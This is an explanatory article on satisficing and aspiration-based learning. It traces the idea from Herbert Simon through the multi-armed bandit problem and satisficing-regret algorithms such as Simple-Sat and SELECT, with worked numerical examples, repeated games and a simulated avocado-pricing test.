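# Satisficing bandits and aspiration-based learning in repeated games

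## What satisficing, aspiration levels, bandits and repeated games are

Satisficing is choosing an option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. The standard is the chooser's aspiration level, the lowest payoff that counts as a success. A satisficer keeps an option that reaches this level and looks for another when the option falls short. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and engineers have built mathematical models of such choosers, and the models differ in where the chooser ends up. In some, it settles on an option that is good enough. In others, its aspiration level rises until only the best option meets it, or it keeps switching forever. Much of this work studies either the bandit problem, in which a single learner faces options with unknown average rewards, or the repeated game, in which each learner's payoff also depends on what other learners do.

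### Simon's satisficer

The idea goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his alternatives, attaches a payoff to every possible outcome and works out which alternative leads to the highest one. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder payoff function with as few as two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by the aspiration level.

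Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any offer above that is satisfactory and any offer below it is unsatisfactory. This two-valued function rates $16,000 and $25,000 the same, although a sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon had two replies to this objection. If extra money matters less and less to the seller, the function may be a fair approximation to his finer preferences. More importantly, the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, and so never get to choose between the two. "Take the first satisfactory offer" is then a complete rule of choice, and it needs no comparison with later offers.

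Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game chess position allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position, instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. This was a rough trial on himself, not an experiment, but it shows why he thought the difference between "good" and "best" mattered so much in practice.

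If the aspiration level is fixed, there may be no option that meets it, or so many that it hardly guides the choice. Simon therefore let it change over a sequence of choices. It falls when satisfactory alternatives are hard to find, until some option meets it, and rises when they are easy to find, until few options do. A chooser who fails to find a satisfactory option can also keep the same aspiration and widen the search to alternatives not considered before. The more an organism relies on wider search, the more "persistent" Simon called it. He offered the rise and fall of aspirations only as "a vague principle" and noted that it could be formalized in several ways, and the choice of formula matters a great deal.

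An appendix to the paper uses the house example again to discuss how the seller should set his acceptance price. The optimal price on any day equals the price he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offers and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. To calculate it, he needs almost complete information about the offers he may get on each later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it up or down as he sees the offers, until he accepts one. Simon considered this second procedure the one people are capable of.

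The word "satisficing" came a year later. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, trace it to Simon's 1956 paper, which combined "satisfy" and "suffice" and illustrated the idea with a mathematical model of foraging. The creature in that paper has "neither the senses nor the wits" to discover an optimal path, as quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017).

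In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) remarked that choice with adapting aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal choice in the long run, once the costs of search are counted. He gave no proof there, and he cared more that a satisficer can choose with modest calculation and very incomplete information. Later models can test his conjecture about equivalence, and bandits are the simplest place to start.

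### The bandit problem and the cost of wanting the best

A bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average rewards the learner does not know and can discover only by trying them. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain the name by imagining a slot machine with several levers; an ordinary slot machine has one arm and, like a bandit, takes people's money. They considered clinical trials a worthier application, with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients. The number of rounds is the horizon, T. In the basic problem, the arms' averages never change and do not react to the learner, so the learner is playing against nature.

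The running example is a bandit with three arms, which pay 1 with probability 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and otherwise pay 0. A two-arm version keeps only the 0.8 and 0.4 arms. This version closely resembles the problem with which Robbins (1952) began the subject in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, where a player tosses either of two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head.

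Statisticians score a learner by its standard regret, the total expected shortfall of the chosen arms from the best arm:

regret = Σ (μ* − μᵢ) × E[nᵢ]

Here μ* is the mean of the best arm, μᵢ the mean of arm i, and E[nᵢ] the expected number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds. A learner that pulls the three arms 70, 20 and 10 times in 100 rounds has a regret of 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4 = 6. The learner cannot compute this figure because it does not know μ*, so regret is a measure for someone analysing the learner from outside.

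The first rule Robbins tried was to toss the same coin again after a head and switch to the other after a tail. On the two-arm running bandit, a learner using this rule leaves the 0.8 arm one time in five and the 0.4 arm three times in five. In the long run it spends three quarters of its rounds on the better arm and earns 0.7 per round. This is more than the 0.6 it would get by alternating blindly, but it remains 0.1 per round below what it would get by always playing the better arm, however long play lasts. Robbins calculated that the long-run loss is at most about 17.2 cents per toss for any pair of coins.

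A learner with a longer memory might instead try each arm once and then always pull the one with the higher average so far, but this can fail too. With probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the better arm yields 0 on its first trial and the worse arm yields 1. The worse arm's average then stays above 0 while the better arm's stays at 0, so the learner never pulls the better arm again and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. This kind of bad start alone reduces the reward by 0.032 per round on average, or about 320 over 10,000 rounds.

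Robbins's remedy was to make the learner sample each coin at certain rounds, fixed in advance and increasingly rare, regardless of past results. At all other rounds, the learner takes the coin with the better average. Its average reward then converges to that of the better coin. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) notes that the scheme became a prototype for a class of rules in control engineering. Robbins's scheme left open how much of this forced sampling is necessary.

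Lai and Robbins answered that question. Take any rule whose regret, on every bandit in the class under study, grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Such a learner must pull each inferior arm at least about (log T)/I times when T is large, so its regret grows at least as fast as log T. The number I measures how much one pull helps to tell the inferior arm from the best one. For an arm that pays 1 with probability p, against a best arm that pays 1 with probability q,

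I(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with natural logarithms throughout.

As a rough argument, suppose a learner gives up on the 0.4 arm after m pulls. An arm whose true mean is slightly above 0.8 could have produced the same results with a probability of roughly e^(−mI). In that case the learner has abandoned the best arm and loses reward in nearly all of the T rounds. To keep the expected loss small, T × e^(−mI) has to stay small, so m must be at least about (log T)/I. The learner needs more evidence when the horizon is longer because a wrong dismissal then loses more reward. The restriction to rules that do well on every bandit is essential, because a rule that always pulls the first arm has no regret when that arm is the best, even though its regret is very large otherwise.

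Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that match the bound. Their learner normally pulls the arm with the best average among those it has sampled often. It returns to a rarely sampled arm when an optimistic estimate of that arm's mean, its upper confidence bound, reaches that best average. This estimate rises slowly as the rounds pass, so the learner eventually returns to every arm.

The formula gives I = 0.028 for the 0.7 arm and 0.382 for the 0.4 arm in the running bandit. The learner must pull the 0.7 arm about 35.5 × log T times and the 0.4 arm about 2.6 × log T times. Regret grows at least as fast as 4.6 × log T, which is about 42 at T = 10,000 and 64 at T = 1,000,000. The theorem holds in the limit of large T, so these figures are only a guide. The bound for the two-arm version is about 10 at T = 10,000.

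More than three quarters of the three-arm figure comes from telling 0.7 from 0.8. A learner satisfied with 0.6 doesn't need to make that distinction. A satisficing bandit problem therefore sets a threshold S, a fixed aspiration level for an arm's mean reward, and replaces standard regret with satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls from S. Simon's house seller can see at once whether an offer reaches $15,000, but a single pull does not reveal an arm's mean. Reverdy and colleagues therefore treat satisfaction with an arm's mean and satisfaction with a single observed reward as separate objectives.

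### Repeated games

In a repeated game the same players meet in the same situation round after round, and each collects a payoff every time. The running example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in a single round of this game, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, while in each of the other three cells some player gains by switching to defection. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not efficient, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are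 efficient, because any change would hurt the player who is getting 4. An efficient outcome can therefore be unfair, and it need not have the largest total payoff.

Calculating players can sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. Suppose each threatens to defect for ever after the other's first defection. A player who defects on a cooperator then gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. The threat is enough to sustain cooperation if a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third of the same payoff now. But the players must foresee the punishment and weigh it against the immediate gain, whereas the typical aspiration learner only checks whether what it has earned was enough.

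To such a learner, the game can look like a bandit with two arms. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperation yields 3p on average and defection yields 3p + 1, so defection is better by 1 whatever p is. But p can change, because the other player is learning too. If both learners find the better arm, each ends up with 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

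"Optimal" can only mean the 0.8 arm in the running bandit example, but it has at least three meanings in a game. Readers can't interpret a claim that some learners reach the optimum without knowing which meaning applies.

It can mean the best reply to what the other player is doing now. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is always defection, which earns 4 against a cooperator. It can also mean the equilibrium of the single game, in which both players give a best reply at the same time. Here both defect and earn 1 each. These standards differ because defecting on a cooperator is a best reply, but the outcome is not an equilibrium, since the cooperator would do better to defect too. Finally, it can mean the joint outcome with the largest total, which is mutual cooperation. The players don't reach this outcome by giving best replies.

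Aspirations can lead learners to any of these. If both players aspire to 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. If both aspire to 0.5, mutual defection also satisfies them, and they may repeat it endlessly. Endless repetition of an outcome that satisfies every player is called a lock-in. Models differ in how a dissatisfied learner responds. Under the Bush–Mosteller rule, for instance, it shifts its choice probabilities gradually instead of switching outright.

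### What distinguishes one aspiration learner from another

A satisficing learner's behavior depends greatly on whether its aspiration comes from the learner itself, the engineer who designs it, or the experience of its peers. The aspiration may stay fixed, or it may move with the learner's own latest payoff, a long average of payoffs, or somebody else's success. A learner that remembers only the last round can abandon a good arm after one unlucky result, while one that keeps averages is less likely to do so but can hold on to an early error. Once the learner is satisfied, random rewards may still disturb it, as may a tremble, which is a rare random change in its action, its choice probabilities or its aspiration. Without any disturbance, the starting point can determine where play ends. Whether play ends well depends on which meaning of "optimal" is used.

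Robbins's learner with the two coins is a convenient first example. It counts a head as success and a tail as failure, so its aspiration can be anywhere between 0 and 1. This aspiration is built into the rule and never changes. The learner remembers only the last toss and switches coins after every tail, even a tail from the better coin. It therefore never settles on the two-arm bandit in the running example, and spends a quarter of its rounds on the 0.4 arm.

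## A fixed threshold in an unchanging bandit

Robbins's two-coin learner never settles because it reacts to every single toss. The learners in this section judge an arm by its average over many pulls, and they compare that average with a threshold S that stays the same throughout. The arms' means stay the same too. The satisficing regret of such a learner over T rounds is

satisficing regret = E [ Σ max(0, S − μ(Aₜ)) ],

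where Aₜ is the arm it pulls in round t, μ(Aₜ) is that arm's mean, and the sum runs over all T rounds. Pulling an arm with a mean of S or more adds nothing. Pulling any other arm adds its shortfall from S.

With S = 0.6 in the running bandit, the 0.8 and 0.7 arms meet the threshold and the 0.4 arm falls 0.2 short. A learner that stays on the 0.7 arm for 10,000 rounds has no satisficing regret, but its standard regret is 1,000 because it earns 0.1 less per round, on average, than the best arm would. The learner that pulled the three arms 70, 20 and 10 times had a standard regret of 6, and its satisficing regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Its 70 pulls of the best arm each earned 0.2 more than S on average, but this surplus does not cancel the shortfall. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) point out in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* that the problem would be trivial if it did, because any reasonable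 bandit algorithm earns more than S on average in the long run.

Two distances determine how hard the problem is. The satisficing gap is the distance from S down to the best arm below it, and the exceeding gap is the distance from S up to the best arm overall. Both are 0.2 here. The threshold is realizable, meaning at least one arm exceeds it.

Algorithms built for standard regret do not solve this problem. A rule that matches Lai and Robbins's bound pulls the 0.4 arm about 2.6 × log T times, so its satisficing regret is about 0.52 × log T. That is only 4.8 at T = 10,000 and 7.2 at T = 1,000,000, but it grows without limit because the learner keeps checking whether the 0.4 arm might be better than the 0.8 arm, which a satisficer does not need to know.

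### From required confidence to mean reward

The first satisficing objective for bandits applied the threshold to single rewards. Reverdy and Leonard (2014), in *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems*, showed that this problem is equivalent to a standard bandit in which each arm's mean reward is replaced by its probability of producing a reward above the threshold. In the running example, rewards are 0 or 1, so the arms still score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the learner still has to find the best one.

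A year later Reverdy and colleagues applied the threshold to the arm's mean instead. This suits a foraging animal that needs a minimum amount of food per day and makes many small choices in that time. They also added a required confidence, 1 − δ. Their learner holds a belief about each arm and revises it after every reward. Pulling an arm whose mean is below the threshold incurs regret only if the learner gave the arm a probability of 1 − δ or less of meeting it. With δ = 0.05, a learner that is 96% sure such an arm meets the threshold incurs no regret for pulling it.

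Reverdy and colleagues showed that bounded regret is possible when δ is above 0. To reach a given confidence, a learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pulls, where ε is the difference in means it has to detect, and this number does not depend on T. But the result depends partly on how regret is counted, since a learner that is confident but wrong can keep pulling a bad arm without adding to its regret. For δ = 0, which requires certainty, they concluded that the learner never stops exploring and that its regret must grow at least as fast as log T.

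Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) found in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that this last conclusion is wrong. Reverdy and colleagues had derived it from a different problem, in which a learner pulls k arms in every round and has to find the k best. In the running bandit with S = 0.6, k would be 2, so the learner would need both the 0.8 and the 0.7 arm. It would have to pull the 0.4 arm at least about 5.2 × log T times to be sure that arm wasn't one of the best two. A satisficer needs only one arm that passes, so once it has the 0.8 arm, it doesn't need to know how the other two compare.

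Michel and colleagues also dropped the required confidence, so their regret counts every pull of a failing arm, however sure the learner was that the arm would meet the threshold. This is the definition given at the start of the section. Their printed formula puts the expectation inside the maximum, which would let good luck in some runs offset bad luck in others, but their proofs count every failing pull. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, write this regret as the expected sum of shortfalls. Hüyük and Tekin, in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019), extend it to arms with several kinds of reward, each with its own threshold.

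### Simple-Sat

Michel and colleagues' first algorithm, Simple-Sat, has three steps:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. If any arm's average so far is at least S, pull the arm with the highest average.
3. If no arm's average reaches S, pull an arm at random, with equal chances. Then go back to step 2.

The threshold lets Simple-Sat recover from the bad start that ruined the "try each arm once" learner in the two-arm bandit, where the 0.8 arm yielded 0 on its first pull and the 0.4 arm yielded 1. After such a start Simple-Sat also turns to the 0.4 arm, but it compares that arm's average with the threshold of 0.6. If the next pull yields 0, the average falls to 0.5. Both arms are then below the threshold, so Simple-Sat chooses at random and collects the evidence it needs about the 0.8 arm.

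The proof that its regret stays constant bounds the number of pulls of the 0.4 arm when S = 0.6. One pull comes from step 1. Others come from step 2, when the arm's average happens to be 0.6 or more. After n pulls, the probability of this is at most exp(−n × 0.2²/2), and these probabilities sum to at most 2/0.2² = 50 over all n. The remaining pulls come from step 3, where the learner is as likely to pick the 0.8 arm as the 0.4 arm, so the expected number of step 3 pulls is the same for both. But it can only pick the 0.8 arm in step 3 while that arm's average is below 0.6, and the same calculation shows that this happens at most 50 times on average. The 0.4 arm therefore gets at most 101 pulls in expectation for any T.

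For any set of arms, the bound is

satisficing regret ≤ Σ (Δᵢ + 2/Δᵢ + 2Δᵢ/Δ*²),

where the sum runs over the failing arms, Δᵢ is arm i's distance below S, and Δ* is the exceeding gap. In the running bandit this gives 0.2 × (1 + 2/0.2² + 2/0.2²) = 20.2. Zhang and colleagues state the bound without the constants, in which form it reads 0.2 × (1 + 1/0.2² + 1/0.2²) = 10.2, and this figure is correct only up to a constant factor.

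The bound is loose for the running bandit because it also covers much noisier rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of the lucky average is at most exp(−2n × 0.2²) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the probability that an average is far from its mean. The same proof then gives a bound of 5.2. The ideal standard learner's 0.52 × log T exceeds 5.2 only when the horizon T is above about 20,000, so a constant bound can be larger in a short problem.

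Lai and Robbins's learner has to keep going back to abandoned arms, because playing the current arm cannot show whether another one is better. Simple-Sat does not need to do this, because it only has to detect whether its current arm is below S, and every further pull of that arm provides evidence about that. If it has wrongly abandoned the 0.8 arm, it loses nothing by the satisficing measure while it plays the 0.7 arm. It still has to try every arm in the worst case, as Michel and colleagues stress, but the amount of exploration it needs does not depend on T.

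This explanation depends on the learner continuing to check its arm, which a learner that explores first and then commits does not do. Suppose it pulls each arm of the two-arm bandit ten times and then commits to the one with the higher average. The 0.4 arm comes out ahead about 1.5% of the time. The expected satisficing regret from this error is 0.003 per round, or about 30 over 10,000 rounds and 3,000 over a million. A longer trial makes the error rarer but never impossible, so for any fixed trial length the regret grows in proportion to T. The learner could lengthen the trial as T increases, but then the regret from the trial itself grows with T. Under Reverdy and colleagues' definition with δ above 0, the same learner could avoid regret by being confident enough.

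Simple-Sat adapts an earlier rule for standard regret. According to Michel and colleagues, *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) assumes that the learner knows the best arm's mean and a bound on its lead over the next best. The learner can use these to calculate a value between the two arms' means, and its standard regret then stays constant. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2019) later showed that knowing the best mean is enough. An adaptation of its algorithm gives constant satisficing regret even when S equals the best mean, a case that Simple-Sat's bound excludes because the exceeding gap is zero. *Guaranteed Satisficing and Finite Regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2019) proposed a simple rule that converges to a passing arm and proved that the rule's regret is finite if S lies between the best and second-best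 means.

Simple-Sat settles on an arm, but not necessarily the best one. If the first pulls of the 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 arms yield 0, 1 and 0, which has probability 8.4%, it keeps playing the 0.7 arm as long as that arm's average is at least 0.6. With positive probability, it never switches. Its expected standard regret therefore grows in proportion to T, while its satisficing regret stays constant.

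A second algorithm by Michel and colleagues, SAT-UCB, explores more selectively. If some arm's average is at least S, the learner pulls one such arm. If none is, it picks at random among the arms whose upper confidence bound is at least S. If there are no such arms either, it pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as a standard algorithm would. This last step handles thresholds that no arm can meet, but it makes the regret bound higher in the realizable case. A 7 replaces the last 2 in Simple-Sat's formula, which raises the bound for the running example from 20.2 to 45.2.

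In their experiments, Michel and colleagues used 20 arms with means from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and S = 0.8. Over 100 runs, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret levelled off, while the regret of the standard algorithm UCB1, which always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, kept growing. The regret of Reverdy and colleagues' satisficing algorithm also kept growing, and it did worse than the standard algorithm they had derived it from. SAT-UCB+, a simplified version of SAT-UCB that leaves out the random choice, performed best, but it has no proof of constant regret. An earlier draft of the paper contained a proof for essentially this version, but a reviewer found an error in it.

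### SELECT

Simple-Sat's bound contains the term 2/Δᵢ, which becomes very large for an arm just below S. The learner needs about 1/δ² pulls to reject an arm with a mean of S − δ, and each pull adds δ to the regret, so the total regret from that arm is about 1/δ. This is tolerable with three arms. But if the arms are prices, there may be infinitely many of them, with means below S but arbitrarily close to it. The satisficing gap is then zero, and the bound is useless. Choosing at random among so many arms also adds a lot of regret.

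Feng and colleagues' algorithm SELECT gets around both difficulties. It builds on any ordinary bandit algorithm whose standard regret grows more slowly than T, and it works in stages. With UCB1 or a similar algorithm, stage i goes as follows:

1. Run the ordinary algorithm for 4ⁱ rounds and record its choices. Pick one of these rounds at random. The arm pulled in it is the candidate.
2. Pull the candidate another 4ⁱ times.
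3. Calculate the candidate's lower confidence bound, which is its average in this stage since step 2 began minus √(4 log n / n), where n is the number of pulls in that average. Keep pulling the candidate for as long as this bound is at least S. Once it falls below S, drop the candidate and start the next stage.

An algorithm with low regret spends most of its rounds on good arms, so an arm drawn at random from its record is likely to be good. The expected distance between the candidate and the best arm roughly halves with each stage. Step 2 is needed because the lower confidence bound of a little-tested arm is very low, and without more data the learner would reject good arms as well as bad ones.

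In the running bandit, the test is strict at first. In stage 3 the learner has 64 pulls of the candidate and subtracts 0.51, so even an arm that gave a reward of 1 every time would score 0.49 and fail against S = 0.6. In stage 4 it has 256 pulls and subtracts 0.29, which normally leaves the 0.8 arm at about 0.51. The 0.8 arm first has a good chance of passing in stage 5, after about 680 rounds, when the learner subtracts 0.16 and the arm scores about 0.64. The 0.7 arm still fails in that stage, with about 0.54, but usually passes from stage 6 on. SELECT therefore rejects a good-enough arm for a while and favors the best one, although it is designed only to reach S.

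This strictness lets the learner drop failing arms quickly. A failing arm's lower confidence bound is nearly always below S already, even if the arm misses S only slightly. Feng and colleagues show that once step 3 begins, the learner needs on average no more than one further pull to drop such an arm. An average or an upper confidence bound would take much longer to fall below S.

Their proof of constant regret weighs the regret of each stage against the probability of reaching it. Regret roughly doubles from one stage to the next because the stages get longer. But once the margin of error is well below the exceeding gap, the candidate is probably a passing arm and probably survives the test, so the learner moves on to another stage with a probability of at most 1/4. Each further stage therefore adds at most about half as much expected regret as the one before, and the total stays bounded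 however large T becomes.

For K arms, SELECT's satisficing regret is at most on the order of the smaller of K/(exceeding gap) and √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The √(KT) bound is smaller when the problem is short and the exceeding gap is tiny. Neither bound depends on the satisficing gap, whereas Simple-Sat's bound is on the order of K/(satisficing gap) + K/(exceeding gap)².

No learner can do much better in general. Feng and colleagues prove that for every learner and every exceeding gap Δ below 1/20, there is a K-armed bandit on which the learner's satisficing regret is at least of order K/Δ, provided T is at least K/Δ². This is the worst case, and a learner can do better on bandits where the failing arms lie far below S. Feng and colleagues therefore added a variant, SELECT-BoBW, that ends step 2 early if the candidate's upper confidence bound falls below S. Its regret is of order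 K divided by the larger of the two gaps, again apart from logarithmic factors.

The approach also works for a continuous range of arms. If the reward is a concave function of the arm, such as a revenue curve with a single hump, the regret bound is of order 1/(exceeding gap), times a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. If the learner only knows that the reward cannot change faster than a certain rate, the bound in d dimensions is of order 1/(exceeding gap)^(d + 1). When the learner chooses a single number, regret is therefore of order 1/(exceeding gap)², and lower bounds show that this is unavoidable too.

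Feng and colleagues tested SELECT-BoBW on four arms with means 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and S = 0.7, over horizons of up to 7,000 rounds, with 5,000 repetitions. Their version reused data from earlier stages, which the basic algorithm discards. The satisficing regret of SELECT-BoBW, SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+ hardly rose after 2,500 rounds. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far, kept accumulating regret when used alone, but SELECT with Thompson sampling inside it had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested.

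### Rare large losses

An algorithm with constant expected regret can still occasionally incur very large regret. Feng and colleagues call a satisficing regret light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least about as fast as exp(−x^ζ), for some ζ between 0 and 1. SELECT's regret is not light-tailed, because on some two-armed bandits it exceeds T/14 with a probability of at least ¼ × exp(−2(log T)²). At T = 10,000 this lower bound is below 10⁻⁷⁴, so the result does not show that large regret is a practical danger.

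The light-tailed variant, SELECT-LITE, lengthens its stages more gradually and uses a wider margin in the test. Its expected regret is still constant, but the bound is weaker. For a K-armed bandit, the exponent on 1/(exceeding gap) rises from 1 to about 1.4 with ζ = 0.1 and to about 3.9 with ζ = 0.4. In simulations on the same four arms, average regret was only slightly higher than SELECT's, and large losses were rarer. The smaller ζ produced the thinner tail, contrary to what the theory suggests. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the early stages lengthening faster with the smaller ζ, which lets the learner find a passing arm after only one or two of them.

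Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, whose work Feng and colleagues build on, proved that this combination is impossible for standard regret, because any algorithm with light-tailed regret has expected regret that grows like a power of T instead of log T.

### Pricing avocados

For a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues took the weekly prices and sales of organic avocados in the New York region in 2015. Over 52 weeks, the average price ranged from $1.65 to $2.34 and sales averaged 17,106. They fitted a straight line to the data,

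weekly sales = 32,724 − 7,678 × price,

with random variation of 4,100 (one standard deviation) around it. A simulated seller then chose prices between $0 and $4, faced demand from this line, and tried to keep its expected revenue above a threshold. Feng and colleagues divided all quantities by 4,100 and set S = 8.0, which corresponds to a revenue of $32,800 per week. The best price on the fitted line is $2.13. It brings in about $34,900, or 8.5 in the same units, so the exceeding gap is 0.5.

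Over 1,000 simulated runs, SELECT's satisficing regret stopped rising after about 3,000 rounds, while the regret of the other three algorithms continued to rise. One of the three was LinUCB, a standard algorithm for rewards with a linear structure. SELECT used LinUCB in its own first step, so its advantage over LinUCB is a fair measure of what SELECT's test adds. The other two, SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+, were at a disadvantage because they treated the prices as a grid of separate arms and could not use the linear demand curve.

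This was an easy pricing problem, though. On the fitted line, every price from about $1.61 to $2.65 meets the threshold, and that range includes every weekly price in the data. The demand curve is weekly, so 3,000 rounds correspond to about 58 years. The constant result depends on demand staying the same for all that time, and Zhang and colleagues show that even a single change at an unknown time can bring back growth with log T.

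### Where S lies among the arms

In these algorithms S comes from outside. A cloud operator may have to complete 99% of requests on time, and retailers often aim to have products in stock 90 to 95% of the time. Neither figure tells the learner how many of its options pass. The running bandit shows how much depends on this:

| S | Arms that pass | Satisficing gap | Exceeding gap | Simple-Sat's bound |
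|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 22.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 366 |

With S between 0.7 and 0.8, only the best arm passes, so a satisficer that settles has found the optimum. At S = 0.75, it has to distinguish means of 0.7 and 0.8 from a threshold only 0.05 away, so the bound is about 18 times as high as at S = 0.6. The bound is still constant, and the expected numbers of pulls in Simple-Sat's proof show that here even the standard regret is at most 487 for every T.

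This is consistent with Lai and Robbins, whose bound for the same three arms grows with log T, because their theorem covers only rules that do well on every bandit. Simple-Sat with S = 0.75 is not such a rule, since it may stay on the 0.8 arm forever when the arms have means of 0.9 and 0.8. A threshold between the best and second-best means contains information about the arms that a standard learner has to get from its own pulls. Setting S in that range takes either luck or a good deal of prior knowledge about the best arm.

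If S is below 0.4, every arm passes and satisficing regret is zero whatever the learner does. With S = 0.3, there is a 2.4% chance that Simple-Sat's first three pulls yield 0 from the 0.8 arm, 0 from the 0.7 arm and 1 from the 0.4 arm. It then continues with the 0.4 arm and may never leave it, and its standard regret grows by 0.4 per round while it stays. A low threshold can still be sensible if early rewards are worth more than late ones, a case Russo and Van Roy (2022) study in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*.

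## Thresholds out of reach, changing rewards and limited budgets

Simple-Sat and SELECT keep satisficing regret constant if some arm's mean exceeds S, the means never change and the learner can pull any arm without limit. All three conditions may fail for a seller with an ambitious revenue target, seasonal demand and limited stock.

### A threshold above every arm

With S = 0.9 in the running bandit, even the 0.8 arm falls 0.1 short, so every learner's satisficing regret grows by at least 0.1 per round. Any arm's shortfall from S is 0.1 plus its shortfall from the best arm. Over T rounds this gives

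satisficing regret = 0.1 × T + standard regret.

The first term is the same for all learners, so a learner can reduce its satisficing regret only by reducing its standard regret. When the threshold is out of reach, a satisficer therefore has the same task as a maximizer.

Simple-Sat performs badly on this task. Once its averages are accurate, none of them reaches 0.9, so it keeps choosing among the three arms at random. Its standard regret grows by (0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.17, per round. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to nearly 1,700, compared with about 42 for Lai and Robbins's bound.

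SAT-UCB avoids this because it stops exploring an arm at random once that arm's upper confidence bound is below S. The 0.4 arm's bound drops below 0.9 after a number of pulls that grows only with log T, and the other two arms' bounds drop below it later. Once all three are below 0.9, SAT-UCB behaves like an ordinary bandit algorithm. According to Feng and colleagues, its standard regret then grows with log T, the best possible rate.

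SELECT needs no special step when the threshold is out of reach. With S = 0.9, the lower confidence bound of the 0.8 arm almost never reaches the threshold, so the learner drops each candidate right after the compulsory pulls and starts a longer stage. It picks each candidate at random from the ordinary algorithm's record of pulls, so the candidate's expected shortfall equals that algorithm's average shortfall per round. The compulsory pulls therefore add about as much regret as the run that produced the candidate, and each stage has about twice the ordinary algorithm's regret.

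For K arms, Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT's standard regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the algorithm inside it has a bound of that order. This bound holds for the worst set of arms, so it is not directly comparable with SAT-UCB's log T, which applies to a fixed set. Within a single run of SELECT, though, regret can grow unevenly. At T = 10,000 the learner is in its sixth stage and has been pulling one candidate since about round 6,800. If that candidate is the 0.7 arm, these pulls alone have added about 320 to its regret. In the avocado simulations, SELECT still had lower standard regret than the other algorithms when the threshold was out of reach.

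Neither SAT-UCB nor SELECT has to know beforehand whether any arm can meet S.

### A learner with an unattained target

A simpler rule shows what can happen without such a fallback. In Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, the learner gives each arm the value

value = (arm's share of all pulls so far) × (arm's average reward − S)

and pulls the arm with the highest value. This is the simple rule for which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved finite regret.

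Multiplying every value by the total number of pulls gives a score for each arm without changing their order. Each pull of an arm changes its score by the reward minus S. If the arm's mean is above S, its score rises on average, so the learner tends to stay with it. With a mean below S, the score falls on average until another arm overtakes it.

With S = 0.9, all three arms in the running bandit example pay less than the threshold on average. The 0.8 arm loses 0.1 per pull relative to the threshold, the 0.7 arm 0.2 and the 0.4 arm 0.5. The learner always pulls the arm with the smallest accumulated loss, which keeps the three losses roughly equal. Its pulls therefore approach a ratio of 10 : 5 : 2, or 59%, 29% and 12% of the rounds. It never settles on one arm, and its standard regret grows by about 0.076 per round. A threshold of 1.0 spreads the pulls more evenly, in a ratio of 3 : 2 : 1,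 and raises the regret to 0.1 per round.

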